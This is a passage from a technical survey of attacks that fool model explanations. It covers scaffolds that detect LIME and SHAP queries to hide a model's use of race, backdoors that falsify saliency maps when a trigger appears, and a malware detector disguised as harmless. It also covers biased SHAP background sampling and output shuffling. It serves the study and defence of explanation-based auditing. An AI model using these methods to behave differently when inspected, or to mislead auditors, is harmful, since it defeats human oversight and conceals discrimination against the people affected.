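The reason is that SHAP scores must add up to the gap between the real prediction and the background output, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. KernelSHAP enforces it through its weights. With $M$ features, a query that keeps $s$ of them gets the weight

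$$\frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{s}\, s\, (M - s)}$$

This weight is infinite when $s = M$, so the fitted linear model has to match the model's output on the real record exactly. The wrapper can't change that output without changing the decision. If the foil can't account for the output, the credit has to go to other features, including race.

LIME has no such constraint. The real record is at most one of thousands of points that the linear model fits, and $\psi$ supplies the outputs for nearly all the others. In one COMPAS example from Slack and colleagues, race had a LIME coefficient of −0.42 before the manipulation and 0 afterwards, while the foil's coefficient rose from 0 to 0.42.

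### More features and a second foil

Real datasets have more than three features, which helps the developer. If $k$ features besides race differ from the background, the leftover credit is split equally among race and those $k$ features, so race gets only $1/(k+1)$ of it.

A realistic background also helps, because it contains both values of the foil. Suppose that $u$ is 1 in half of the background records, and that an applicant has $r = 1$, $u = 0$ and two other features that differ from the background. The average output is now ½, and fixing $u = 0$ usually lowers it to 0. Averaging over all feature orders gives the foil an attribution of −0.375, and race and the two other features 0.29 each. The foil's attribution is the largest in absolute size, even though $f$ and $\psi$ give different outputs for this applicant.

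A second foil makes it harder for the developer to hide the use of race. $\psi$'s answer can't be worked out from either foil alone, so the two share the credit. In the same example with two foils, each gets about −0.14, while race and the two other features get about 0.26 each, so race is again tied for first. But if the leftover credit were spread over 100 features instead of three, race would get about 0.01 and rank well below the foils.

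### Results on the three datasets

Slack and colleagues kept a tenth of each dataset for testing and measured how often the wrapper displaced the sensitive feature from first place. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues repeated these tests in *Rule of Thumb* (2026). All figures are percentages of the test records.

| Data | LIME, 2020 | LIME, 2026 | SHAP, 2020 | SHAP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, one foil | 100 | 100 | 84 | 98.1 |
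| Communities and Crime, one foil | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.0 |
| German credit, one foil | 91 | 100 | 85 | 100 |
| COMPAS, two foils | nearly all | 99.7 | 67 | 65.0 |
| Communities and Crime, two foils | nearly all | 100 | 71 | 99.0 |

The wrapper almost always worked against LIME. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) repeated the COMPAS test for LIME, and the wrapper again displaced race in every case, whether it used one foil or two.

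Two foils worked less well than one against SHAP in most tests. On COMPAS, Rawal and colleagues found that race ranked first for 35.0% of defendants, one of the foils for 41.2%, and some other feature for 23.8%. This is consistent with the calculation above, in which race ties with unrelated features whenever $f$ and $\psi$ disagree.

The two sets of results differ most on Communities and Crime with two foils, where race stayed in first place for 29% of communities in 2020 but only 1% in 2026. The later figure is closer to what we would expect from the arithmetic, because this dataset has about 100 features and COMPAS has seven. The gap is too large to be chance in a test of about 200 communities. Rawal and colleagues say they followed the original set-up exactly, so it isn't clear what caused the gap.

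Counting only which feature ranks first also overstates the attack's success. With one foil, SHAP ranked race second for 55% of the COMPAS defendants in Rawal and colleagues' tests, and gender second for 40% of the German applicants. An auditor who looked at SHAP's top two features would often have seen the sensitive one. LIME ranked the sensitive feature second much less often, for 23.1% of the COMPAS defendants and only 1% of the German applicants.

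### Is the SHAP version still the original model?

The wrapper is useful to the developer only if it still makes the same decisions as $f$. The LIME version matched $f$ on every test record. The SHAP version matched it on 91% of test records for COMPAS, 80% for German credit and 75% for Communities and Crime.

The detector's error rate on real records is about twice the loss in fidelity. When the detector mistakes a real record for a query, it sends the record to $\psi$. A random foil agrees with $f$ half the time, so only half of these mistakes lower fidelity. A fidelity of 75% therefore implies that the detector misjudged about half of the real communities. On COMPAS, the same reasoning gives about 18% of the defendants.

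For those records, the foil decided the outcome, so a high attribution for it was correct. The wrapper had become a different model, which used race for some communities and the random foil for others. In the 2020 test with one foil, the foil displaced race in the SHAP explanations for all of the communities, but for about half of them the explanation was arguably true, so the result is much weaker evidence of deception than the 100% figure suggests.

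This doesn't seem to be an unavoidable flaw. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, built the same wrappers again and got higher fidelity on Communities and Crime:

| Data | Fidelity, Slack and colleagues | Fidelity, Carmichael and Scheirer |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 91% | 91–93% |
| Communities and Crime | 75% | 97–99% |
| German credit | 80% | 83% |

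On the German credit dataset, the wrapper still changes the decisions for about a sixth to a fifth of applicants. The exact figure is uncertain because Slack and colleagues' test set had only 100 applicants, but a bank would notice a change of that size.

Carmichael and Scheirer also measured the detectors' accuracy, averaging the share of real records and the share of artificial records classified correctly. The LIME detectors scored 99%, while the SHAP detectors scored 82% on COMPAS, 85% on Communities and Crime, and 71% on German credit. Together with the fidelity figures, these scores suggest that the detectors missed roughly a quarter of SHAP's queries on Communities and Crime.

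No detector could catch all LIME and SHAP queries. SHAP changes only some of the features in each query, and if the only feature it changes is a random foil, the query looks exactly like another real record. LIME's queries are much easier to spot because its noise affects many values at once.

A developer can adjust how certain the detector must be before it sends an input to $\psi$. Requiring more certainty protects fidelity but lets more of the explainer's queries reach the biased model $f$. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja varied this setting on COMPAS, using explainers they had modified to produce more realistic queries. Race ranked first in the explanations more often when the wrapper used $f$ more readily.

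### How accurate the detector has to be

Slack and colleagues also trained detectors of varying accuracy, measured by F1 score, on COMPAS. LIME kept ranking race first until the detector was fairly good, but once the F1 score passed about 0.8, the wrapper almost always worked. SHAP began to give misleading results at about 0.45, but the change was gradual, and hiding race completely required a very accurate detector.

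The abrupt change for LIME makes sense if we treat its linear model as an average over the queries. If 40% of the queries go to $\psi$ at random, the foil gets about 40% of the credit and race gets about 60%. If 60% go to $\psi$, the shares are reversed. Race therefore falls from first to second place for nearly everyone at about the same point, even though its score declines smoothly. With SHAP, the leftover credit depends on the record, so different people's rankings change at different points.

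In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) replicated the COMPAS results and found almost the same pattern, with a sharp change for LIME above an F1 score of 0.75 and a gradual one for SHAP from about 0.5. They mostly used the original code, so their replication confirms that the published results follow from that code but provides less evidence about whether the method works on other data or with other implementations.

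They then tried to combine the strengths of the two methods by multiplying each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The combination kept identifying race until the detector's F1 score reached about 0.75 and then got worse more gradually than LIME alone.

But Chauhan and colleagues tested the combination only against detectors built for LIME or for SHAP, and they acknowledge that a fair comparison would need a detector built for both. Multiplying the scores also has a weakness: if race has a LIME score of 0, the product is 0 whatever its SHAP score. And if a wrapper recognises both kinds of query, the foil gets a high score from both methods and ranks first.

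### Changing the explainer's settings

An auditor won't necessarily use the settings that the developer expected, so Slack and colleagues changed several of them after training the COMPAS wrappers. For LIME, they changed the distance measure and varied the kernel width, which controls how quickly a query's weight falls with its distance from the original record. The widths ranged from a fifth of the default to about 1.25 times the default. The wrapper worked equally well each time.

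The SHAP detector had been trained with a background of ten cluster centres. Using five or fifteen centres instead made no difference. A background of zeros made the manipulation more effective, perhaps because a record with zeros in many fields is easier to recognise.

Changing the explainer mattered much more. Wrappers built for LIME failed against SHAP, and those built for SHAP had mixed success against LIME. This is to be expected, because a detector trained on LIME's queries learns to spot noisy values, but every value in a SHAP query comes from either the record or the background, and only the combination is unusual.

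In the scenario that Carmichael and Scheirer describe, the developer doesn't know which explainer the auditor will use, so a wrapper trained for only one would be risky. The developer could train a detector on both kinds of query, but SHAP's queries are harder than LIME's to tell apart from real records, and the detector would have to recognise them without mistaking more real records for queries.

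Other explainers can be even harder to fool. Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tested IME, an older method that estimates Shapley values by repeatedly replacing part of a record with existing values from the data. They found it quite robust to the scaffold even without changes. This suggests that the weakness comes more from how KernelSHAP fills in missing features than from Shapley values themselves. Baniecki and Biecek's survey lists several ways to expose or weaken a scaffold.

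### An artificial test

A model that uses only race is an extreme case, but we know that a correct explanation of it would attribute its predictions to race alone. The correct explanation is less certain for Dimanov and colleagues' fine-tuned networks.

Such a model would be too inaccurate to deploy, and an auditor who checked its accuracy would reject it before running LIME. In the COMPAS data, 81.4% of defendants are labelled high-risk but only 51.4% are African-American, so the rule must be wrong about at least 30% of defendants. Calling everyone high-risk would be wrong about only 18.6%.

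The foils are also unrealistic in two of the three datasets, where Slack and colleagues used random columns they had added themselves. If an explanation attributed predictions of reoffending to a column of random numbers, an auditor would surely ask what the column was. The loan rate in the German data is a more plausible foil, and the wrapper worked there too, although the SHAP version had poor fidelity.

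In other ways, a real developer would have an easier task. Instead of a random column, $\psi$ could be a sensible model trained without race, which would agree with $f$ about most people. This would reduce both of the SHAP version's main problems, because SHAP would have less unexplained credit to share out and a record sent to the wrong model would usually get the same answer anyway.

This has a limit, because the more often the two models agree, the less discrimination there is to hide. A developer with a model like Begley and colleagues', which made almost the same predictions without depending on sex, could deploy it without a scaffold.

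Slack and colleagues didn't test a realistic pair of models. Using one probably wouldn't change the LIME result much, since almost none of LIME's queries reach $f$, however complicated $f$ is. The SHAP result would depend on how often the two models disagree and how well the detector separates SHAP's queries from real records.

### Honest models on inputs with missing features

The scaffold deliberately gives different answers to artificial inputs, but models that nobody has tampered with can also behave strangely on them. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) trained an image transformer to find tumours in brain scans. It correctly detected a tumour in a complete scan, but changed its answer to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant parts of the image and left the tumour visible.

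As they blacked out more of each scan, the model's answers shifted systematically towards "healthy", even when they left alone the central parts of the image, where tumours were most likely to be.

Researchers call this missingness bias. To measure it, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often the model predicts each class on complete inputs and on inputs with features removed. The measure is the KL divergence between the two sets of frequencies. If a model calls half of the complete scans healthy but 90% of the masked ones, the bias is

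$$0.9 \ln \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln \frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

It would be 0 if masking left the frequencies unchanged. This measure can miss errors that cancel out, since a model's predictions could change on many scans while it still classifies half of them as healthy.

LIME and SHAP base their scores on the model's predictions for artificial inputs, such as a scan with a patch blacked out. If blacking out an irrelevant patch pushes the prediction towards "healthy", the patch looks like evidence of a tumour. A harmless feature can therefore get a high score even if nobody has manipulated the model. Odd behaviour on artificial inputs isn't enough for an auditor to conclude that the model contains a wrapper.

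Models designed to accept missing values aren't necessarily better. Sridhar and colleagues also tested XGBoost, a widely used method for tabular data that can handle empty fields. On two of the three medical datasets, leaving fields empty produced more bias than filling them with average values.

Their remedy makes a small correction to the model's output and leaves the model itself unchanged. They replace the logits $z$ that the model produces for a masked input with $Wz + b$. They choose the matrix $W$ and the vector $b$ so that the corrected prediction matches the model's prediction for the complete input as often as possible. Across eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, this correction often reduced the bias more than retraining the model on masked inputs. On the brain scans, it also improved the LIME and SHAP explanations, whose highest-ranked features better preserved the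 model's original prediction on their own.

The correction would be little help against a scaffold, though. It can undo a general drift towards one class because the logits for a masked scan still contain some information about the tumour. In a scaffold, the output for an artificial input comes from $\psi$, which does not use race. If $\psi$ copies a random column, its output contains no information about race, so adjusting it cannot recover $f$'s prediction.

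## Models whose attributions are false only when a trigger is present

A scaffold switches to its innocuous model when it detects an explainer's query. A model's trainer can also make it switch behaviour when an input carries a particular mark, such as a small white square in the corner of a photograph. Researchers call this hidden behaviour a backdoor and the mark its trigger.

Backdoors normally change a model's predictions. The attacker adds a trigger to a small part of the training images (Subramanya, 2024, *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor*). The trained model then performs well on clean images but gives the answer the attacker chose when the trigger appears.

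Fang and Choromanska (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, trained networks in which the trigger changes the saliency map but not the prediction. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, trained networks in which the trigger can change the map, the prediction or both. They published a revised and extended version as *Disguising Attacks with Explanation-Aware Backdoors* (2023).

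### Training on clean and marked inputs

Both teams start with an ordinary trained network, add the trigger to copies of some training images, and fine-tune the network on clean and marked images together. Their loss builds on Heo and colleagues' heatmap penalty but treats clean and marked images differently.

For a clean image, the loss rewards the right prediction and penalises any difference between the network's saliency map and the original network's. For a marked image, it penalises any difference from the map the tamperer wants. The tamperer also chooses the label for marked images, either keeping the true one to preserve the prediction or substituting another class to change it.

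### Birds and chest X-rays

Fang and Choromanska used photographs of 200 bird species and chest X-rays showing 14 diseases. They chose triggers that wouldn't look suspicious. The trigger for the birds was a popular photo filter, and the trigger for the X-rays was a moiré pattern, the wavy lines that appear when someone photographs a screen.

They targeted Grad-CAM, the input gradient, and VisualBackProp, which traces strong activations back to the pixels without using gradients. In one version of the attack, the trigger moves the high scores to the edge of the image. In the other, it lowers the scores of the pixels that originally scored highest. Like Heo and colleagues, they set the thresholds for success by looking at the maps.

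The table gives the results for the version that moves the heat to the edge. The bird figures are top-1 accuracy. The X-ray figures are areas under the ROC curve, which measure how well a network ranks patients with a disease above those without it.

| Network and target | Clean maps still normal | Marked maps false | Performance, clean | Performance, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19, birds, original | – | – | 80.6% | 76.1% |
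| Grad-CAM | 99.4% | 99.5% | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Input gradient | 94.6% | 79.1% | 73.3% | 71.2% |
| VisualBackProp | 92.1% | 99.7% | 74.4% | 67.7% |
| ResNet50, birds, original | – | – | 81.7% | 78.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 99.8% | 99.8% | 82.3% | 77.2% |
| Input gradient | 90.7% | 43.5% | 77.7% | 75.9% |
| VisualBackProp | 98.5% | 99.9% | 81.4% | 78.1% |
| DenseNet121, X-rays, original | – | – | 0.837 | 0.818 |
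| Grad-CAM | 99.9% | 83.7% | 0.837 | 0.820 |
| Input gradient | 99.0% | 75.0% | 0.822 | 0.810 |
| VisualBackProp | 100.0% | 94.0% | 0.836 | 0.825 |

The photo filter alone lowers the original VGG19's accuracy by 4.5 points, so only part of the lower accuracy on marked birds comes from the tampering. Most of the altered networks did nearly as well as the originals on clean images, but the bird networks with false input gradients and the VGG19 with false VisualBackProp maps lost between 4 and 7.3 points. A user who knew what accuracy to expect might notice the drop.

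The input gradient was the hardest to falsify. Fang and Choromanska had difficulty training on full-resolution maps, so they shrank the maps for the gradient and VisualBackProp during training.

Fang and Choromanska also trained networks to falsify the attributions of all three methods at once. On ResNet50, this raised the success rate for the input gradient from 43.5% to 95.7%, with 80.1% accuracy on clean images. They say that joint training greatly improved the attack on the gradient for the bird networks, but on VGG19 the success rate for the same version of the attack fell from 79.1% to 53.7%.

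One example uses a table of credit card customers. For ordinary records, the gradient pointed to credit limit and payment history as the main predictors of default. When the trigger was present, meaning that education and marital status were listed as unknown, it pointed to sex. Someone could tamper with a model this way to make it look discriminatory, which is the opposite of what the developers in the fairness scenarios want. Fang and Choromanska say that the trigger induces bias in the model, but the attribution alone can't show that, and they don't report whether changing a customer's sex changed the prediction.

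They also swapped the two losses, so that ordinary images get false maps and only images with the trigger get accurate ones. They propose using this for access control, with the trigger as the key. On VGG19, 98.1% of Grad-CAM maps were false without the key and 99.8% were normal with it, although accuracy without the key fell to 75.8%. This version would also suit a developer who wants to mislead an auditor but still needs accurate attributions for debugging.

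### Three outcomes

Noppel and colleagues altered a small convolutional network, ResNet20, that was originally 91.9% accurate on CIFAR-10. Their trigger was a white square with a black border, four pixels wide, in the bottom-right corner. They targeted the input gradient, Grad-CAM, and Relevance-CAM, which weights a network's feature maps with LRP relevance scores instead of gradients.

They studied three effects of the trigger. In the first, the map is false but the prediction stays correct. In the second, which they call a red herring, the map is false and the prediction also changes, here to "automobile". In the third, which they call full disguise, the prediction changes but the map stays the same as for the clean image. In the results below, the false map was always a picture of a square.

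Before comparing two maps, they scale each one to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the maps, their mean squared difference is $2(1 - \rho)$, which is 0 for identical maps, 2 for uncorrelated ones and 4 for exact opposites. This holds only roughly for the gradient, because they also combine three colour channels. The table compares the maps for clean images with the original network's maps, and the maps for marked images with the ones the tamperer wanted.

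| Outcome and target | Accuracy, clean | Map difference, clean | Marked images with the intended prediction | Map difference, marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False map, right prediction: gradient | 91.7% | 0.603 | 81.6% | 0.120 |
| Grad-CAM | 91.6% | 0.097 | 89.3% | 0.043 |
| Relevance-CAM | 91.3% | 0.114 | 88.8% | 0.057 |
| False map, changed prediction: gradient | 91.7% | 0.502 | 100% | 0.031 |
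| Grad-CAM | 91.7% | 0.041 | 100% | 0.029 |
| Relevance-CAM | 91.7% | 0.048 | 100% | 0.029 |
| Normal map, changed prediction: gradient | 91.6% | 0.393 | 100% | 0.612 |
| Grad-CAM | 91.3% | 0.071 | 99.9% | 0.113 |
| Relevance-CAM | 90.9% | 0.082 | 99.8% | 0.121 |

Accuracy on clean images barely changed. The gradient maps for those images changed much more than the other maps, with differences of 0.39 to 0.60, but a user would need the original network to see this.

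Changing the prediction turned out to be easier than preserving it, probably because a network that always outputs "automobile" when the square is present no longer has to recognise anything else in the picture. To preserve the prediction, the network has to recognise the object and still produce a map that doesn't highlight it.

The false maps clearly misrepresent the networks. If a network still distinguishes dogs from ships when the trigger is present, a map that highlights the same square for both can't explain its answers. When the prediction changes, the trigger must be the cause, because the network classifies the same pictures normally without it.

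In one case of full disguise, the network called a picture of a dog an automobile, while the map highlighted the dog's head. Anyone looking at the picture would see that the answer was wrong, but the map wouldn't show that the square had caused the error. Full disguise is therefore more useful to a tamperer when nobody looks at each picture or when the right answer isn't obvious. Such models can also mislead defences that rely on attributions.

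An unmanipulated attribution map might not always reveal the trigger. Noppel and colleagues found that all three methods highlighted the square trigger in a ResNet20 with an ordinary backdoor. Subramanya found that attribution maps highlighted triggers effectively in transformers but not in convolutional networks. ResNet20 is convolutional, so the two findings seem to conflict, and it isn't clear how often someone tampering with a model would need to falsify its maps to hide the trigger.

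Noppel and colleagues also tried two less conspicuous false maps. One was a fixed blurry pattern, meant to suggest that the attribution method had failed, and it worked almost perfectly for Grad-CAM and Relevance-CAM. The other was the original map inverted, with a difference of about 1.15. Most of that difference may come from how the target is defined. Noppel (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, defines it as 1 minus the original map. If the original map averages 0, the target averages 1, so no map scaled to average 0 could differ from it by less than 1.

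A single network could also respond to four triggers, each a different coloured shape that produced the matching shape on the map. Its accuracy was at least 91.2% on clean images and between 84.6% and 88.3% on marked ones, depending on the trigger and the method. On a second dataset of German traffic signs, full disguise changed the prediction for almost every marked sign, and accuracy on clean signs stayed within two percentage points of the original 98.4%.

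### Other attribution methods and SmoothGrad

A network trained to falsify one method's attributions usually didn't falsify those of the others. After training against Grad-CAM, the difference between the attribution maps and the target square was 0.043 under Grad-CAM, 0.35 under Relevance-CAM and 2.3 under the gradient, so the gradient maps looked nothing like the square. Training against all three methods at once produced the square under each, but accuracy on marked images fell to about 80% when the attack was meant to leave the network's predictions unchanged.

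SmoothGrad helped only a little. In a red-herring attack, using it instead of the plain gradient raised the difference from the target attribution by 0.112. When Noppel and colleagues included SmoothGrad in the loss, the difference fell to 0.011, with 90% accuracy on clean images. Manipulating SmoothGrad directly therefore seems to reduce accuracy much less than manipulating it through the plain gradient, as Heo and colleagues tried, at least on a small network.

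### Malware that looks harmless

Noppel and colleagues also applied the red herring to an Android malware detector. They used 129,728 apps, of which 12,735 were malicious, training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from 2015 and 2016. The detector was a network with two hidden layers. Its input was a list of each app's features, such as the permissions it requests and the web addresses in its code.

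The trigger was a set of ten web addresses, which an attacker can add to an app without affecting how it works. The trigger is meant to make the detector classify the app as harmless and make the gradient highlight the ten features most common in harmless apps. Full disguise would make little sense here, because an analyst would be suspicious of a "harmless" app whose attribution highlighted signs of malware.

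The attack worked on every malicious app that contained the trigger. On average, 99.9% of the ten highest-ranked features were the ones Noppel and colleagues had chosen. For apps without the trigger, 88.3% of the ten highest-ranked features were the same as in the original detector.

| Apps without the trigger | Original detector | Altered detector |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.679 | 0.672 |
| Precision | 0.659 | 0.574 |
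| Recall | 0.700 | 0.810 |

Although the F1 scores were similar, the altered detector caught more malware, and 43% of the apps it flagged were harmless, up from 34%. The altered detector's figures are averages over ten runs, and its precision varied considerably between them. Someone replacing a detector already in use might notice the extra false alarms, but a new customer would have no earlier detector for comparison.

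### A tampering supplier and an unsuspecting user

In most of the other cases, a developer misleads an auditor about a model's general behaviour, but here the person misled may be the model's user. Fang and Choromanska imagine a hospital that downloads a network from an untrusted source. A clinician learns to trust the network's maps because they look sensible, then acts on a false one when an X-ray contains the moiré pattern.

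Noppel describes three possible tamperers: a supplier who sells or publishes the model, a company that trains models for others, and an intruder who replaces a model already in use. The user can test the model and its attributions on clean data and find nothing wrong, because the tamperer intends the attributions to be accurate for clean inputs.

Unless the developer uses the version with a key, this kind of backdoor is also a poor way to hide a model's reliance on race from an auditor, because the attributions for ordinary applicants would still reveal it.

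The tamperer usually also needs a way to put the trigger on the right inputs. A malware author can add web addresses to an app, and someone could stick a mark on a traffic sign. Some triggers, such as a moiré pattern or a missing entry in a form, can occur by chance, so a backdoor that uses one could mislead the user without further action by the tamperer. The trigger could also appear during testing and reveal the backdoor.

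In the 2022 version of their paper, Noppel and colleagues observed that these backdoors change a network's weights more than ordinary backdoors do. A user who receives only the altered network can't measure that change.

### Later work

One advantage of a backdoor is speed. Without one, an attacker has to compute a separate alteration for every input, which took Noppel about 90 seconds for ten images with Grad-CAM. Once the model contains the backdoor, adding the trigger to an input takes almost no computation.

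In 2025, Noppel and Wressnegger gave up this advantage to attack models without controlling their training. They poisoned the training data so that a trigger changed the prediction, then slightly altered each input containing the trigger to produce the attribution map they wanted.

*Model-Manipulation Attacks Against Black-Box Explanations* (Hegde, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) extended model manipulation to explanation methods that only query the model. In October 2026, Neuer, Noppel and Wressnegger examined how backdoors in vision transformers affect attributions, in a paper listed on Noppel's research page, *Dr. Maximilian Noppel*. Fang and Choromanska's image networks and ResNet20 were all convolutional, not transformers.

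## What access each manipulation needs and which explanations it fools

A developer can shift every logit without any data or training, while a backdoor requires a training set and a way to add the trigger to the right inputs. The table compares the eight cases.

| Case | What changes | Data needed | Must the developer know the explainer? | Cost | Methods fooled | Methods that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
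| Logit shift (Srinivas and Fleuret; Lerma and Lucas) | One connection, or the last layer's weights | None | Only that it explains logits | None | Gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM | Any method applied to probabilities or logit differences |
| Loan model and "42" (Anders and colleagues) | Weights, plus an extra feature in the loan model | A rule linking two features; training images for the "42" | Not for the loan model; yes for the "42" | None for the loan model; up to 0.9 points of accuracy for the "42" | Gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LRP | Attributions projected onto the data manifold |
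| Heatmap fine-tuning (Heo and colleagues) | Weights | Training images | Yes, with some transfer | 1.6 points of accuracy on average, 3.1 at most | Grad-CAM, LRP, sometimes the gradient | SmoothGrad, until accuracy fell sharply |
| Penalty on one feature (Dimanov and colleagues) | Weights | Labelled records | No | 7–19% of predictions changed | Possibly all six tested, including LIME and SHAP, but the low scores may be correct | None of the six kept its old scores |
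| Facade (Wang and colleagues) | Weights, in a wider network | Texts, not always from the same task | Only that it uses gradients | 1–2% of predictions changed on two tasks | Gradient, SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients, mostly |
| Attention penalty (Pruthi and colleagues) | Weights | Labelled texts and a list of words to hide | Yes | From nothing to 16 points of accuracy | Attention weights | Deleting words, in principle |
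| Scaffold (Slack and colleagues) | A wrapper around the model | A sample of real records | Yes | No predictions changed for LIME, 9–25% for SHAP | LIME, SHAP | IME, and SHAP against a wrapper built for LIME |
| Backdoor (Fang and Choromanska; Noppel and colleagues) | Weights | Inputs with and without the trigger | Yes | Up to 7.3 points of accuracy on clean inputs | Gradient, Grad-CAM, VisualBackProp, Relevance-CAM | Usually, methods left out of the training |

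The logit shift and the loan model don't change any predictions, because the first exploits an exact redundancy in the softmax and the second exploits one in the features. The other methods rely on training, which usually changes some predictions. Most of them also need a neural network, although a scaffold can wrap any kind of model. Baniecki and Biecek found that most published attacks on explanations assume a neural network.

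### Choosing the records that SHAP compares against

Some manipulations do not change the model. SHAP compares a prediction with the predictions for a set of background records, so whoever supplies those records can influence the scores.

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) describes a company whose model treats one group worse than another. An auditor can see the gap, but the company argues that acceptable features explain it. To check this, the auditor uses a version of SHAP that divides the gap among the features. For privacy reasons, the company hands over only a sample of records from each group. It draws the first sample honestly but chooses the second, the background, to make the sensitive feature look unimportant.

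This works because the sensitive feature's score is an average over the background records. Suppose gender gets a score of −0.4 with background records from one half of the men, and −0.1 with records from the other half. A random sample gives about −0.25. If the company takes 90% of its sample from the second half, the score shrinks to −0.13. The method also penalises samples whose model outputs are distributed differently from those of the whole group, so that the chosen sample doesn't look suspicious.

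Across 46 attacks with samples of 200 records, the median reduction in the sensitive feature's score was about 90% on COMPAS and a bank marketing dataset. It was about 50% on Adult and Communities and Crime, although one attack there reached 90%. In one example from Adult, gender went from the most negative score to the sixth most negative.

The company can only exploit differences that already exist between background records. If the model is $f = r$ and the two groups differ in $r$, every comparison attributes the whole difference to race, so no choice of records can lower race's score. The same limit applies to any model that adds a fixed amount for the sensitive feature. The scaffold, by contrast, was tested on models of this kind.

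The method also handles only one sensitive feature at a time and works only on versions of SHAP that fill in missing features without regard to the known ones.

### Reassigning the scores

A company that hosts someone else's model can alter its outputs even if it lacks the model's weights and training data. *Fooling SHAP with Output Shuffling Attacks* (Yuan and Dasgupta, 2024) starts with a model that ignores gender and adds a wrapper that sorts a batch of people by score, then reassigns the scores in favour of men. The most extreme version gives every man a higher score than every woman. A milder version moves down the list and swaps a woman's score with a man's whenever he is directly below her.

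The wrapper needs only the scores and each person's gender, but it changes individual predictions, which the eight manipulations above try to preserve.

Yuan and Dasgupta prove that Shapley values can't detect the shuffling. Suppose a woman scores 0.8 and a man 0.6, and the wrapper swaps their scores. The average is 0.7 before and after the swap. Shapley values are computed from such averages, so gender gets a Shapley value of zero.

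The proof is limited, though, because the wrapper does nothing when it receives one person alone or a batch in which everyone has the same gender. The woman would get 0.8 on her own but 0.6 in the batch. An attribution of zero is right for the 0.8, but the decision about her uses the 0.6.

If the scores have to add up to the output she actually receives, gender gets the difference. For linear models, Yuan and Dasgupta derive the attribution

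$$\Phi_{\text{gender}} = f'(x) - f(x)$$

where $f$ is the original model and $f'$ is the shuffled one. This gives −0.2 for the woman and +0.2 for the man. Practical versions of SHAP can therefore detect the shuffling to varying degrees, even though exact Shapley values in the proof cannot.

In *The Unseen Hand*, Khan and Khan (2026) try to make the shuffling harder to notice by swapping neighbours at random over several passes. They report that SHAP then gives the protected feature a near-zero score, and that fairness measures move towards their ideal values.

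Whether the second claim holds depends on the data and the measure. On a diabetes dataset, five passes with a 25% chance of each swap reduced the demographic parity gap from 0.47 to 0.04, but changed the equal odds measure from 0.03 to −0.23. On German credit, the demographic parity gap started at −0.06 and widened in five of the six settings, to as much as −0.14. The algorithm always moves the same group down the list, which narrows the gap if that group starts with the higher rate and widens it otherwise.

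### Recoding age and race

In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept the model fixed and changed only how the explainer's data represented a feature. For one person in a census dataset, they grouped ages into 12 equal ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range. The SHAP score for age fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from first to fifth in importance.

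Suppose, for example, that a model adds 0.02 to an applicant's score for each year of age, and that the average age in the background data is 45. A 30-year-old's age then gets an attribution of 0.02 × (30 − 45) = −0.3. If three-quarters of the background is under 50, replacing every age under 50 with 40 and every other age with 60 keeps the average at 45 but shrinks the attribution to 0.02 × (40 − 45) = −0.1.

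However, SHAP now explains the score of a 40-year-old, which is 0.2 higher than the real applicant's. Hwang and colleagues therefore check whether the SHAP scores still add up to the original decision. They searched for age ranges that pushed age as far down the ranking as possible while keeping the rate of matching decisions above a set minimum. The scores matched the original decision for 88.6% of people in the income data with two ranges and 94.7% with six.

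In data on public health insurance, putting Black and White people in the same category brought the importance of race close to zero, and the SHAP scores still matched 98% of the original decisions. The resulting attribution cannot show how the model treats Black people compared with White people, because the recoded data no longer distinguish them.

In separate experiments, grouping ages moved age by up to 20 places in the ranking. But those experiments involved retraining the model on the grouped data, so some of that change may reflect a real difference in how it used age.

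### Why Integrated Gradients held in one case and failed in others

The facade mostly failed to fool Integrated Gradients, but the loan model and the "42" training did fool it. Wang and colleagues explain the facade's limited effect by implementation invariance, the property that two models with the same outputs on every possible input get the same attributions. They argue that because the merged model's predictions were almost the same as BERT's, its attributions should be too.

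But plain gradients are also implementation invariant, because two models that agree on every possible input are the same mathematical function and so have equal gradients. If implementation invariance protected Integrated Gradients from the facade, it should have protected plain gradients too. The property also doesn't apply to models that are merely similar.

Completeness is a better starting point, because a facade that barely affects the output can barely affect the total of the scores. But individual scores can still mislead when the total is correct. In the loan model, scores of 400.1 for income and −400 for taxes made gender's −0.9 look trivial, but left the total unchanged because they offset each other.

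In the first-word facade, the other words' scores were too small to cancel much of the first word's score. On its own, the facade gave the first word an average of 98.2% of the Integrated Gradients attribution in the sentiment task. Suppose its output changes by 0.01 between the baseline and a text with that division of credit. The scores must add up to that change, so even if all the other words' scores have the opposite sign, the first word's score can't be much more than 0.01, which is negligible next to BERT's own scores.

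How well a facade fools an explanation also depends on which explanation it was trained to distort. Wang and colleagues trained theirs to distort the plain gradient, not Integrated Gradients. A facade trained to give one stop word a large positive score and another a large negative score might fool Integrated Gradients better, since Wang and colleagues rank words by absolute value.

The loan model needed no special targeting because its score is linear. In the image experiments, Anders and colleagues trained on the attribution maps themselves. They took absolute values before drawing the maps, so positive and negative scores that cancel in the total could still form a visible "42".

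It is less clear whether they had to target Integrated Gradients. They write that a single network produced the "42" under three gradient-based methods, but they report accuracy for a separate network for each. A method can also be fooled without being targeted. The facade fooled SmoothGrad without being trained to, and it fooled Integrated Gradients on nearly half of the sentiment texts after Wang and colleagues flattened BERT's own gradients.

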